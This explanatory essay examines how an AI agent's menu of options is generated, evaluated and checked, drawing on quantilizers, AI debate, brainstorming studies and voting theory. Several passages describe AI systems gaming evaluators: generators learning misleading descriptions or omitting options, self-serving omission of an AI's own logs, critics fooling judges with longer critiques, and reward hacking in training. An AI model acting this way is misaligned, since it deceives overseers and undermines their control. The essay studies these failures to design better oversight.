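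An agent that takes many steps also has to quantilize over whole plans, not each action separately. If it chooses from the best tenth of actions at each of ten steps, some sequences can become ten billion times as likely as they were under the trusted distribution, which is too large an increase for the limit to offer useful protection.

A quantilizer also can't choose an option that the trusted person would never consider. If administrators never delete activity logs, perhaps out of habit, that option has zero probability, and the quantilizer can't raise it. More generally, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), limiting how strongly an agent optimises significantly reduces its performance, because it restricts all of the agent's planning, and is unlikely to be worth that loss.

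### Does the problem just move into the generator?

A generator that does more than imitate people may need to be very capable. To plan how to halve a company's storage costs, it has to understand the software, the business and probably the people who will judge the plan. If it has aims of its own, it could use that understanding to skew the menu.

Nate Soares of MIRI made a broader version of this objection in 2022, in response to Drexler's earlier idea of dividing AI into separate services. He argued that either the systems would be too limited to matter, or one of them would have enough general intelligence to bring back the whole alignment problem (making an AI pursue what people actually want).

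In his later account of open agencies, Drexler stresses that dividing work among separate systems doesn't require limiting their abilities, and that a very capable model could fill any of the roles. He expects a generator to take its goals from a prompt instead of having its own, and its plans to go through several independent checks before anyone acts on them. In his view, this makes imperfect alignment methods more effective and failures less catastrophic. A related argument is that collusion between capable systems is fragile, so developers can prevent it without making the systems less intelligent.

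Soares and Drexler disagree partly about what separating option writing from evaluation is supposed to achieve. Soares asks whether it solves the hardest part of alignment, while Drexler claims only that it makes the problem easier to manage. Drexler's claim is reasonable for harmful plans, because a critic can reject a plan that it can read.

The claim is weaker for missing plans, because critics can't detect when a generator has withheld a good option. Drexler also acknowledges that language models can imitate characters with goals, including characters that threaten people, so a generator may not always be as neutral as his model requires.

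A generator can produce a skewed menu without having aims of its own. If developers reward it whenever the evaluator approves one of its plans, it gets the same reward for a good plan as for a bad one approved by mistake. If the evaluator wrongly approves one bad plan in a hundred, and its mistakes are independent, a generator that tries a hundred bad plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. Training repeats this search many times and reinforces whatever gets approved. The generator might learn to write misleading descriptions, or to leave out options that make its other plans look worse.

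This problem is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what you care about once someone selects hard for it. *Embedded Agency* distinguishes four forms and warns that the adversarial one, in which something exploits the measure, is especially hard to observe while a system is optimising weakly. A company could therefore test its evaluator with a weak generator, find no problem, and then run into one after upgrading the generator.

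One partial remedy is to reward the generator only for approval of its current step, not for later results. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites experiments by Farquhar and colleagues in which this kind of training prevented language model agents from learning multi-step ways to get a reward without doing the intended task. A generator trained this way would gain nothing by proposing an option now to set up a trick later. It could still gain from a single misleading description if that led the evaluator to approve the option.

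Developers could also avoid training the generator on the evaluator's verdicts. The fixed program at Grupo Santander doesn't learn, and a quantilizer's generator can learn from administrators' past behaviour alone, so neither can learn to fool the evaluator. Without that feedback, they also don't get better at finding options the evaluator rates highly.

### What a separate evaluator needs to see

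Separating the evaluator from the generator may not help much if the evaluator can see only what the generator has produced. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026), an AI agent edited a website to attract more signups from simulated users. In each of six rounds, the agent made a change, and an evaluator kept or reversed it. The researchers compared three ways of deciding whether to keep a change, with three runs of each. The site started with an average of 33.3 signups.

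| What decided whether to keep a change | Share of kept changes that did not increase signups | Average signups at the end |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 56% | 76.7 |
| A separate, stronger model | 44% | 86.7 |
| The signup count | 0% | 113.0 |

The zero in the last row is true by definition, because that evaluator kept a change only if signups rose. The agent claimed an improvement in every round, so its reports were no evidence of which changes worked. The separate model could read all the files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts, and had instructions to reject anything without good evidence. It still kept four of the ten changes that didn't help and rejected three of the eight that helped. For example, it approved a redesigned section that sounded sensible but made the page larger and reduced signups by 23.

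The same model did much better in another task, where it could see the criteria for success, a written list of page requirements such as an email field and between 40 and 80 words of text. The separate model kept no useless changes, whereas half of those kept based on the agent's own claims were useless. This suggests that the model's mistakes about signups came from missing information rather than poor judgement. However, this was a small pilot with one agent model and users whose behaviour followed a formula.

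Direct measurements can also mislead. Signups rose when the agent removed the email verification step, so the evaluator that used the signup count would approve the change. The separate model rejected the change because it would let in unverified signups, and many businesses would agree.

The company would probably do best to give its evaluator both the generator's plans and direct access to the servers. The evaluator could then check for itself whether a deletion is reversible and how much space it would free. It might also notice that the activity logs take up a third of the disk but don't appear on the menu.

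## Do several generators working separately find more of the options?

When several generators work on the same problem, as in Drexler's open agency, their pooled list omits an option only if they all leave it out. How often that happens depends on whether they tend to miss the same options.

Suppose three generators each miss a particular option 30% of the time. If their misses are independent, all three miss it 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the time. Now suppose half of each generator's misses come from a shared blind spot, which makes all three miss the option 15% of the time. In the other 85% of cases, each generator misses it independently about 17.6% of the time, which keeps its overall miss rate at 30%. These independent misses coincide in about 0.5% of all cases, so all three generators miss the option about 15.5% of the time.

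| Number of generators | No misses shared | A tenth of misses shared | Half of misses shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 10.5% | 17.6% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 5.1% | 15.5% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 3.0% | 15.0% |

Two independent generators do better than any number of generators that share half their misses.

Generators can also miss the same options without sharing a flaw, because some options are harder to think of. Suppose each generator misses half the options 10% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. Each still misses 30% on average, but three together miss 6.3% of all options, nearly all of them hard ones, instead of the 2.7% they would miss if every option were equally hard to think of.

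Self-serving omissions are worse because they aren't random. If training has made all three generators reluctant to suggest deleting an AI's logs, they may leave that option out every time, even though their lists are otherwise very good.

### People working alone and in groups

In 1957 Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming, claimed that the average person could think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Researchers tested this by comparing the number of ideas from a group with the number from the same number of people working separately, after pooling the separate workers' ideas and counting repeated ones only once. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 such experiments. In 18 of them, the people working separately produced more ideas. The other four, all with groups of two, found no difference.

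In the first of their own experiments, Diehl and Stroebe gave 48 schoolboys 15 minutes to suggest ways of improving relations between Germans and foreign workers. When the boys expected the researchers to assess them individually, groups of four produced an average of 32 different ideas, and four boys working separately produced 84. The average quality was about the same, but the separate workers produced 13 good ideas and the groups produced three.

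In another experiment, they looked for the cause. Sixty psychology students, again in groups of four, suggested ways to reduce unemployment. Some sat in separate rooms with lights that showed when someone else was speaking, and had to wait until the lights were off before they could speak.

| How the four people worked | Average number of different ideas |
|---|---|
| Together in one room | 56 |
| In separate rooms, taking turns and hearing the others | 38 |
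| In separate rooms, taking turns without hearing the others | 46 |
| In separate rooms, speaking whenever they liked | 103 |
| Alone in the ordinary way | 106 |

Having to wait roughly halved the number of ideas, and hearing other people's ideas made no significant difference. The pattern is clear, although each condition had only three sets of four people.

These experiments with people give only limited support for using several AI generators. Working separately helped people mainly because they didn't have to wait for one another, and models that run in parallel may not have that problem. The experiments also counted ideas without checking whether everyone had missed the same ones. Four people with the same blind spot could produce a hundred ideas and all miss the best one.

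In the same work, students working alone produced about 26 ideas per topic instead of 47 when they expected judges or fellow students to assess their ideas. This result may carry over better, because a generator that has learned to predict the evaluator's verdicts might similarly drop options before anyone sees them.

For a menu, the quality of the best option usually matters more than the number of options. In *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010) asked 44 university students, in groups of four, to invent products that other students might buy. Every student tried two methods. In one, the group worked together for 30 minutes. In the other, its members worked alone for 10 minutes and then together for 20.

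Groups whose members started alone produced about 28 ideas, compared with 12 for groups whose members didn't. Outside raters also scored their top five ideas higher, at an average of 6.0 rather than 5.2 on a ten-point scale of business value. Part of this gain comes from having more ideas to pick the top five from, but the average idea was slightly better too. Ideas that built on the previous suggestion were no better than others.

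Much of the advantage disappeared when the groups chose their own favourites. The five ideas they selected had about the same business value under both methods and scored far below the best ideas they had produced. Stroebe, Nijstad and Rietzschel (2014), in *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, report that people choosing among ideas prefer feasible ones to original ones. A longer menu therefore helps only if the evaluator can recognise a good option that looks unusual.

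There is some reason to doubt the result about quality. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Where the Best and Worst Ideas Come From*, an earlier report by the same three researchers found the opposite, that ordinary teams produced better top ideas in the same amount of time. The finding that people produce more ideas separately is much more secure because many other experiments support it.

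### How alike are language models?

Asking several models is cheaper than asking several people, but models may share more blind spots. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides the most relevant evidence. The researchers tested more than 70 models, 25 of them in detail, on 100 requests with many good answers, including ones for a motto and a metaphor about time. They collected 50 answers per model to each request and used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. They warn that combining several models may not produce real diversity.

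Those scores look high compared with the score of about 0.1 for answers to unrelated requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this is an easy comparison, because any two sensible answers to the same request will have a lot in common. They reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models and found that pairs answering the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored 0.70 to 0.72.

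So a score of 0.75 doesn't show that two models had the same idea. There is still some convergence, because pairs of answers in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs that Schaeffer and colleagues knew to express different ideas. Neither study compared the models with people, who also tend to describe time as a river.

Schaeffer and colleagues then collected new answers from 15 models made by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mentioned a river in 80.5% of their 750 answers. This repetition is a problem if each generator offers only its first idea. But an option has to appear only once to get onto a pooled menu, and the remaining answers contained many other comparisons.

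Most of that variety came from answers that listed several metaphors. The 617 answers that gave one metaphor contained only 11 different metaphors. Another 26 appeared only in the 132 answers that gave a list. Asking one generator for a long list may therefore find more options than asking many generators for their best suggestion. The researchers did not test this directly, and the lists came mostly from five of the models.

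Evidence about shared wrong answers is plentiful but less relevant. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, one covering 349 models and the other 71, to measure how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On the smaller leaderboard this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On the larger one, the figures were 42% and about 13%.

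Models that pick the same wrong answers from a list they are given share misconceptions, but they would not necessarily overlook the same actions if they had to write the list themselves.

Another test by Kim and colleagues comes closer to omission. They had 20 models rate 60 CVs for 30 jobs, then simulated firms that each used a model to choose the top quarter of applicants for interview. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, and the models were judging candidates they were given, not coming up with their own. But if each shortlist is a menu, the result shows how 20 menus can all leave out the same person.

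Similarity also affects evaluators. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark written answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model passed 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the same questions (51% to 41%).

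This evidence is also about wrong answers rather than missing options. Still, it suggests that the evaluator should differ from the generators, and that the generators should differ from one another. An evaluator that shares a generator's misconceptions may accept that generator's bad options and probably won't notice which options the generator left out.

None of these studies asked several models to list an agent's possible actions and then counted how many good actions every model missed. Developers would need that number to know which column of the first table applies to them.

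### Ways to make generators more independent

Using models from different developers seems to help less than one might expect. In Kim and colleagues' leaderboard data, two models from the same company were only 2 to 7 percentage points more likely to share a wrong answer than two models from different companies, after allowing for factors such as accuracy. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99.8% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers know of no public connection between them.

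More accurate models also had more similar errors, and Goel and colleagues report the same trend. Both studies are from early to mid-2025, so they don't show how alike the newest models are. If the trend has continued, choosing the best model from each developer is a poor way to get independence.

A weaker generator can be more useful than another good one if it is different enough. Suppose three good generators share half their misses, and all three miss a given option 15.5% of the time. Adding a fourth of the same kind reduces this to 15.1%, while adding an independent one that misses half of all options reduces it to 7.7%.

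Developers can also vary the instructions. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor, including one that told the model to consider what most language models would write and then write something else. With the two strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% of the answers they could classify to about 35%. But the number of different ideas, weighted towards common ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance, and the share of answers they couldn't classify roughly doubled. Rewording a request seems to make the most common idea less dominant without clearly adding new ones.

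Adding randomness to how a model picks its words has not clearly helped either. Jiang and colleagues tried a method meant to increase variety, and 61% of the pairs of answers still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that little can be concluded from this result about other methods, because there is no good evidence that this one increases variety.

Generators trained on different data should help more, since this could remove the cause of a shared blind spot. But companies often don't disclose their training data, and none of these studies varied only the data.

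Giving the generators different information would be easier. One could be given data on how much space each folder uses, another the company's contracts, and a third its recent customer complaints. The first would probably flag that the logs are large, and the second might be able to check whether the company has to keep them. This seems promising for reducing careless omissions, but none of the studies above tested it. One drawback is that a generator with only part of the information will propose some options that the rest rules out.

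Developers could also give the generators different goals, such as saving money or keeping good records. This would help most if the generators really had those goals. If one model plays every role, a bias from training may persist despite the instructions, as it did in Howe and Carroll's experiments. Keeping the copies in separate conversations may not help, since they could leave out the same option without communicating.

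People are probably the best source of options that are independent of models. Wenger and Kenett, cited by Kim and colleagues, found that models' answers on creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do. Human options needn't be worse, since participants in Choi and colleagues' study liked them about as much as GPT-5's. But nobody seems to have measured how many missing options a person adds to a list that several models have already written.

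It may also be hard to get options that people thought of themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online for comparison, but dropped the answers because they suspected language models had written most of them. A company that asks its administrators for ideas may have the same problem if the administrators consult the same chatbot.

### Merging the lists

Three generators cost about three times as much to run as one. The extra cost may be justified for a decision about customer data, but not for every file the storage agent archives. When generators share half their misses, using ten instead of three more than triples the cost and finds only another 0.5% of the options.

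Someone also has to remove duplicates from the pooled list. If there are 100 options worth considering and three independent generators each find 70 of them, the pooled list has 210 entries but only about 97 different options. Whoever decides which entries are duplicates regains control over how finely the menu divides the options. They could merge "delete the activity logs" into "delete old files", where nobody will notice it, while keeping nine ways of deleting backups separate. They also decide how to word each merged entry.

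Even when software does the merging, the choice of method affects the menu. Schaeffer and colleagues used three standard methods to sort 2,150 metaphors about time into groups by meaning. The methods produced 42, five and four groups. A language model then labelled the same metaphors by what they compared time to, which gave 144 different comparisons. All of these could be reasonable ways to sort metaphors, but they would produce very different menus.

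Diehl and Stroebe didn't tell the assistant who removed repeated ideas whether the ideas came from a group or from people working separately, so the assistant couldn't favour either. A second assistant agreed with the first on 99.64% of all possible pairs of ideas. Most pairs are obviously different, so high agreement is easy to reach. A list of 80 ideas has 3,160 pairs, and the same rate of agreement would leave about 11 of them in dispute.

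Hiding who proposed each option would help with a menu too, but less, because a biased agent merging the lists can favour deleting backups without knowing who suggested it. The storage agent therefore shouldn't do the merging. A simple program could instead merge only entries that run the same command on the same files. It would miss some duplicates, but it couldn't merge a specific option into a vaguer one.

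If the evaluator scores each option separately, a leftover duplicate only wastes time, but a bad merge can remove the best option. If the list is too long to read without further merging, each merged entry should at least link to the original proposals. The evaluator could then open the entry "delete old files" and see that one generator had meant the activity logs.

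## Does it help to reward an opponent for finding missing options?

Generators that work separately have no particular reason to look for options the others left out. The company can give an opponent a reason to look by rewarding it only when it names an option that beats the storage agent's recommendation. Competing proposers in economic models have a similar incentive.

### One counterexample is enough

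When the storage agent recommends buying more storage, it implies that the company has no better option. Confirming this would mean comparing the purchase with every other option, but a single better option is enough to refute it. If an opponent points out that the company could delete the activity logs, the company only has to compare deletion with the purchase.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a training method that uses this asymmetry. Two AI systems take turns making short statements, a person decides which one said the most useful true things, and training rewards each system for winning. In the paper's example, someone asks the two systems, Alice and Bob, where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. If the person can rank any two destinations and both systems play perfectly, Alice can win only by opening with the best destination,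 because Bob would beat anything else by naming a better one.

Alice claims that ∃*x*∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), meaning that the question *q* has an answer *x* that is better than every reply *y* according to the person's verdict *H*. Someone who looks at Alaska alone can check only whether it would make a good vacation. The opponent tests whether Alaska beats every reply, since one winning reply is enough to show that it was the wrong answer.

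Comparing two options may take more than two statements. Alice can object that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob can answer that an expedited one takes two weeks. But Alice can't switch to Hawaii, because Bob has already refuted her claim about Alaska by suggesting Bali. She would lose even if Hawaii were the best destination. This rule makes sense in training, where the aim is to teach Alice to open with Hawaii next time. A company using a debate to make an actual decision would want Hawaii on the menu.

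The argument assumes that the opponent searches as well as the proposer. Suppose the company thinks there is a 30% chance that a better option is missing from the menu. If the opponent would find such an option 90% of the time but reports nothing, the chance falls to about 4%. If it would find one only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to about 28%. A copy of the storage agent could easily do that badly, because it may overlook the same options.

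*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) addresses part of this problem. It describes debates in which the side arguing for the correct answer can win with limited computing time, whatever the other side does. However, these results apply to precisely defined mathematical problems, not to questions like what else the company could do.

The argument also assumes that "better" puts the options in a consistent order, which may be false when someone gives credence to several moral theories. The manager choosing between three job candidates has 70% credence in theories that rank A above B, 60% in theories that rank B above C, and 70% in theories that rank C above A. If he compares each pair by following the majority of his credence, an opponent can refute any choice he makes. Averaging the theories' values, weighted by his credence in each theory, avoids this, but only if those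 values share a scale.

### Paying people to take sides

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) began a line of economic research on why one might hire an opponent instead of asking one neutral investigator to look at both sides. A small example shows why the choice might matter when pay can depend only on the final decision.

Suppose a company is considering two plans, and there may be evidence for each. Searching for evidence about one plan takes effort and succeeds half the time. If the company gets evidence for only one plan, it adopts that plan. If it gets evidence for both or neither, it changes nothing.

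An investigator who searches on both sides brings about a change half the time, but so does one who searches on only one side. A bonus for bringing about a change therefore gives the investigator no reason to do the second search, and no other payment based only on the decision would make both searches worthwhile. Paying two advocates, each only if the company adopts their plan, avoids this problem. If both search, each wins a quarter of the time, and an advocate who doesn't search never wins. Both will search if the prize is more than four times the cost of searching.

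AI training often has the same feature, because the reward depends on the evaluator's verdict. This is a good reason to use a separate opponent rather than just ask the storage agent to criticise its own menu. But these advocates look for evidence about plans everyone already knows, and finding such evidence is easier to reward than finding a new plan.

*Partisan Advocates*, a later paper in this line of research, finds that people who already favour a side cost less to hire than impartial ones, especially when each argues for one side.

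Psychologists have tested how opposition affects group decisions, often using a *devil's advocate*, who argues against a proposal whether or not they believe the objections. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 review in which Schwenk found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who weren't.

According to a Macmillan textbook, the critic in *dialectical inquiry* also proposes a different solution, which is closer to adding a missing option. Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry Effects on Face-to-Face and Computer-Mediated Group Decision Making* that past research found both techniques improved group performance compared with relying on experts without any conflict. This doesn't show whether proposing a solution helps more than objecting.

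Some people doubt that assigned roles can replace real disagreement. An essay in Spirituality & Health, *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), criticises groups that want the benefits of dissent without the conflict, and calls both techniques "pretend dissent". De Dreu and Weingart also cite a 2002 study by Schulz-Hardt, Mayer and Frey, in which teams made better decisions when their members had disagreed before the discussion. The study supports real disagreement, but it doesn't compare real dissenters with assigned ones. If the difference matters for AI, an opponent rewarded in training for beating the storage agent may work better than a copy instructed to play devil's advocate.

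### Debate between language models

Early results looked very good. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), non-experts chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate between AI models, compared with 60% without help. With weaker models as judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. But the debaters had read a text that the judges couldn't see, so they may have helped mainly by quoting evidence.

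Experiments from 2026 instead use debaters that are more capable than the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about little-known technologies, one true and one false. Judges chose between the statements before and after reading the debate.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve maths problems and, in a separate role as critic, to attack its own solutions. A weaker model judged whether each solution was correct. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest.

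In a February 2026 post, Elasky and Nakasako had two copies of a model each write a solution to a programming problem and then debate. In a comparison condition, each copy defended its solution without responding to the other.

| Experiment | Judge | What the figures measure | Without an opponent | With an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | People | How often the judge picked the true statement | 41.3% | 57.6% |
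| Carro and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | How often the judge picked the true statement | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | How often the judge picked the true statement | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Kenton and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Share of problems the trained model solved at its best | 72.6% | 74.7% |
| Elasky and Nakasako | GPT-5-nano | How often the judge was right when both solutions were wrong | 62% | 11% |

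The gain for people is real but modest, since guessing at random would give 50%. They started below 50% partly because the researchers deliberately included many people with false beliefs about the topic. A single AI adviser arguing for one statement didn't help. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance.

In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the change in accuracy after the peak matters more than the two-point difference. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy declined as training continued. Its accuracy held up for much longer with a critic, so an opponent can make it harder for a generator to learn to fool the evaluator. But the critic also learned to fool the judge. In early runs it won almost every time by writing longer critiques, so the researchers limited their length. Limits of up to 150 words worked, though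 they may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle point.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for the mixed results. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles. The stronger model in each pair proposed and criticised solutions, and the weaker one judged them. Adding a critic raised the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, by 7 to 16 points for three pairs and made no difference for the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked its claims instead of summarising them. One critique worked as well as a longer exchange, which would reduce the computation needed.

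None of these experiments let an opponent add options to a menu of actions. Carro and colleagues fixed both statements in advance, and the critics in the other two training and judging experiments attacked one given solution without proposing a rival. Elasky and Nakasako's February experiment comes closest because both models wrote solutions. Showing the judge the two solutions alone worked about as well as including the arguments, or better, in nearly every condition, so an opponent may help more by proposing options than by arguing.

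But a better way to free up storage shows that the agent's recommendation wasn't the best, whereas a second program doesn't show that the first one fails. Nor did anyone reward either model for finding something the other had missed. The low accuracy when both solutions were wrong is also worrying. Elasky and Nakasako think the judge assumed that one debater must be right because both answered each other confidently. An evaluator might similarly accept one of two bad plans because an opponent has argued with the agent about which is better.

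### An opponent can skew the menu too

An opponent who can add options has some control over the menu, as does a legislator who can amend a bill. In the earlier example with 60% credence in A's theory, an opponent who favours B can make B1 win under the Borda rule just by adding B2. B2 doesn't have to be a good option or have any chance of winning. A company that rewards its opponent for every addition that changes the verdict would also reward additions like B2.

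Changing the voting rule won't solve the problem in general. *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures* (Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton, 2001) studies candidates who enter or leave an election to change who wins. For example, in an election where the candidate with the most votes wins, a candidate with no chance might withdraw so that their supporters elect an ally.

They consider rules that use only the voters' rankings of the candidates who are standing. Suppose there are at least three possible candidates, voters can rank them in any order, and the rule meets two conditions:

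- If every voter ranks the same candidate first, that candidate wins.
- Removing one losing candidate from the full list never changes the winner.

Dutta and colleagues prove that the rule must then be a dictatorship, in which one particular voter's favourite always wins.

If the voters are moral theories, the evaluator can meet both conditions only by always following one theory. It could choose the most credible one, but then the judge in the murder case would convict. MacAskill's argument from Arrow's theorem was about contraction consistency on every menu, but here even a much weaker condition, about removing a single loser from the full list, leads to dictatorship by one theory.

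Comparing options two at a time protects against near-duplicates, but the theorem still applies. Suppose the manager compares A with B, then compares the winner with C. A beats B and C beats A, so he hires C. If nobody had proposed A, he would have compared B with C and hired B. So someone who wants C to get the job instead of B can propose A, knowing that A will lose.

The theorem doesn't apply to a weighted average, which uses numbers as well as rankings, or to the broad Borda rule, which uses rankings of options that aren't on the menu. It also shows only that some rankings allow manipulation, not that every decision is vulnerable.

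Inviting additions doesn't guarantee that good options will reach the menu. In an example from a 1998 draft by Dutta and colleagues, voters eliminate candidates in a series of majority votes, thinking ahead to later rounds. One candidate wins even though every voter prefers another who chose not to stand. The preferred candidate stayed out because standing would have made a third candidate win, an outcome they liked even less. AI systems voting on behalf of moral theories might also think ahead, and an opponent might then hold back an excellent option because adding it would lead the evaluator to choose something the opponent likes less.

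### Limiting what an opponent can add

A simple precaution is to make the opponent state its option in full before arguing for it. Irving and colleagues tried something similar in a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, revealed a total of six pixels to a judge that couldn't see the rest. The honest program won 88.9% of the time when the dishonest one had to name its digit at the start, but only 74.4% when the dishonest one could adapt its claim during the game. Applied to a menu, this rule would prevent an opponent from improving its option in response to a fair objection, so some useful compromises might never appear.

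A quota on additions limits the damage but doesn't prevent it, since one extra version of B can still overturn a small majority. A quota can also keep out good options. If the menu lacks three, an opponent allowed to add only one will leave out the other two and choose which one the company sees. More opponents would help with the missing options, but would also allow more versions of B.

The company could instead penalize the opponent for useless additions, but it would need to define "useless". It could count any addition that changes the verdict as useful, but that would include B2. Counting only winning options as useful would penalize the opponent for restoring job candidate A to a menu that listed only B and C, because A would lose, even though restoring A would correct the comparison between B and C.

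Penalizing options that lose also discourages long shots. If the reward for a winning option is 10 points and the penalty for a losing one is 1, an opponent gains on average only from options with more than a 9% chance of winning. It would not propose an unusual plan with a 5% chance, even if the plan could save the company a lot of money.

If there is a charge, adding a second opponent could make things worse. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosing verifiable information is costly, a decision-maker can be worse off with more informants. Under some conditions, each informant has less reason to disclose when the others disclose more.

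Fixing how finely options can be divided would block B2 if it split an option more finely than the company allows. It would also stop an opponent from splitting "use customer records" into using them with consent and using them without it, which is the kind of correction an opponent should make.

Ignoring near-duplicates is more promising, but it depends on how the company identifies them. Software that compares wording might treat "delete all logs" and "delete logs older than a year" as the same option, although only one of them keeps the records an auditor needs. It would be better to ignore an added option if one option already on the menu ranks above it under every theory. This removes B2 but keeps job candidate A, whom one theory ranks first. It also does little harm, because an option that ranks below another under every theory shouldn't win anyway.

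An opponent could get around this rule by designing a version of B that ranks above B1 according to some very unlikely theory. The company could ignore theories with less than, say, 5% credence when applying the test, but it would then also exclude options that have advantages only according to those theories.

The company could also stop added options from affecting other options' scores by comparing each addition directly with the current choice and discarding any that lose. B2 would lose to A, so A would remain the choice. This keeps the advantage of the counterexample argument, since the evaluator has to judge only one new option at a time.

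The weakness of this method is that comparisons can form a cycle, as they do with the three job candidates. If the manager starts with B and lets each of the others challenge once, the result depends on the order. When A challenges first, A beats B, then C beats A and gets the job. When C challenges first, C loses to B, then A beats B and gets the job. Whoever schedules the challenges can therefore choose between A and C without adding anything to the menu.

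## Can an evaluator tell that a menu is incomplete?

If an opponent finds nothing to add, the menu may be complete, or the opponent may have searched badly. The company eventually has to stop collecting options and choose, so its evaluator needs a way to judge whether anything important is missing.

### What a complete menu has to contain

A menu that was complete in the sense of listing every option would be far too long to write or read.

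The evaluator could instead check whether the menu covers every kind of option, such as deleting, compressing, moving and buying, and ask for any that are missing. This is quick, but it depends on who chose the kinds. It can also miss options within a kind, since a menu with nine ways to delete backups covers deletion without mentioning the logs.

The company needs a menu that includes every option that would change the verdict. Even a short menu of this kind leads to the same choice as a full list. If there are 40 other ways to buy storage and all are worse than the one on the menu, leaving them out does no harm.

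The difficulty of detecting an incomplete menu depends on the decision rule. If the evaluator scores each option separately, as a weighted average does, only a missing option that beats the current choice can change the verdict. Under the Borda rule, missing options that would lose can also change it, sometimes only in combination. Suppose the evaluator has 70% credence in a theory that ranks A over B and 30% in one that ranks B over A. Adding one slightly worse version of B leaves A ahead by 1.4 to 1.3, but adding two puts B ahead by 2.3 to 2.1. An evaluator who considered the missing options one at a time would wrongly conclude that none mattered.

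Checking completeness is therefore much more practical when the rule scores options separately, because the evaluator only has to look for a better option. Even then, proving that no better option exists may be impossible in practice.

### Proving that nothing better exists

Researchers have studied this problem closely in US discrimination law. If a firm's hiring or lending algorithm selects one group less often than another, the firm can argue that the algorithm serves a legitimate business need. It can still lose if the other side produces a *less discriminatory alternative*, which serves that need equally well with a smaller gap in selection rates. A cautious firm would like to show in advance that no such alternative exists.

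In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) consider a firm that knows everything about the population it selects from. The firm wants to know whether any decision rule is at least as useful to it as the current one and has a smaller gap in selection rates. They prove that this problem is NP-complete, which means that the firm can quickly check an alternative that someone shows it, but no known method can quickly settle every case. With 50 types of applicant, there are about 10^15 ways to decide which types to accept.

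However, they also show that the firm can efficiently get as close as it likes to the smallest possible gap. So even when the firm can't prove that nothing better exists, it can make sure that nothing *much* better does. That would be enough for the company too, since it hardly matters if a missing option would free up one more gigabyte.

However, the firm can do this only because its options form a well-defined set, made up of all the ways of accepting or rejecting known types of applicant. Nobody can define the full set of actions open to the storage agent as clearly.

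A better option may also exist only in theory. Laufer and colleagues show that unless the current rule is already very accurate, some rule with no gap would be at least as useful to the firm, if the firm may randomise its decisions. But they add that there may be no reasonable model that achieves it. So the company should ask whether the menu leaves out a better option that someone could find and use.

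### Knowing when to stop searching

*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) offers a more modest guarantee. Because training a model involves some randomness, a firm that repeats it can get models that are about equally accurate but differ in how they treat groups. The firm trains one model after another, keeps the one with the smallest gap between groups, and wants to know when it can reasonably stop.

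Suppose a firm has trained 100 models in the same way. The next has, on average, about a 1% chance of being the best so far, because each of the 101 is equally likely to be the best. The chance is higher if the first 100 happened to be unusually poor, so Hays and colleagues calculate a more cautious upper limit. With 95% confidence that it holds throughout the search, the limit is 44% after 10 models, 7.4% after 100 and about 1% after 1,000.

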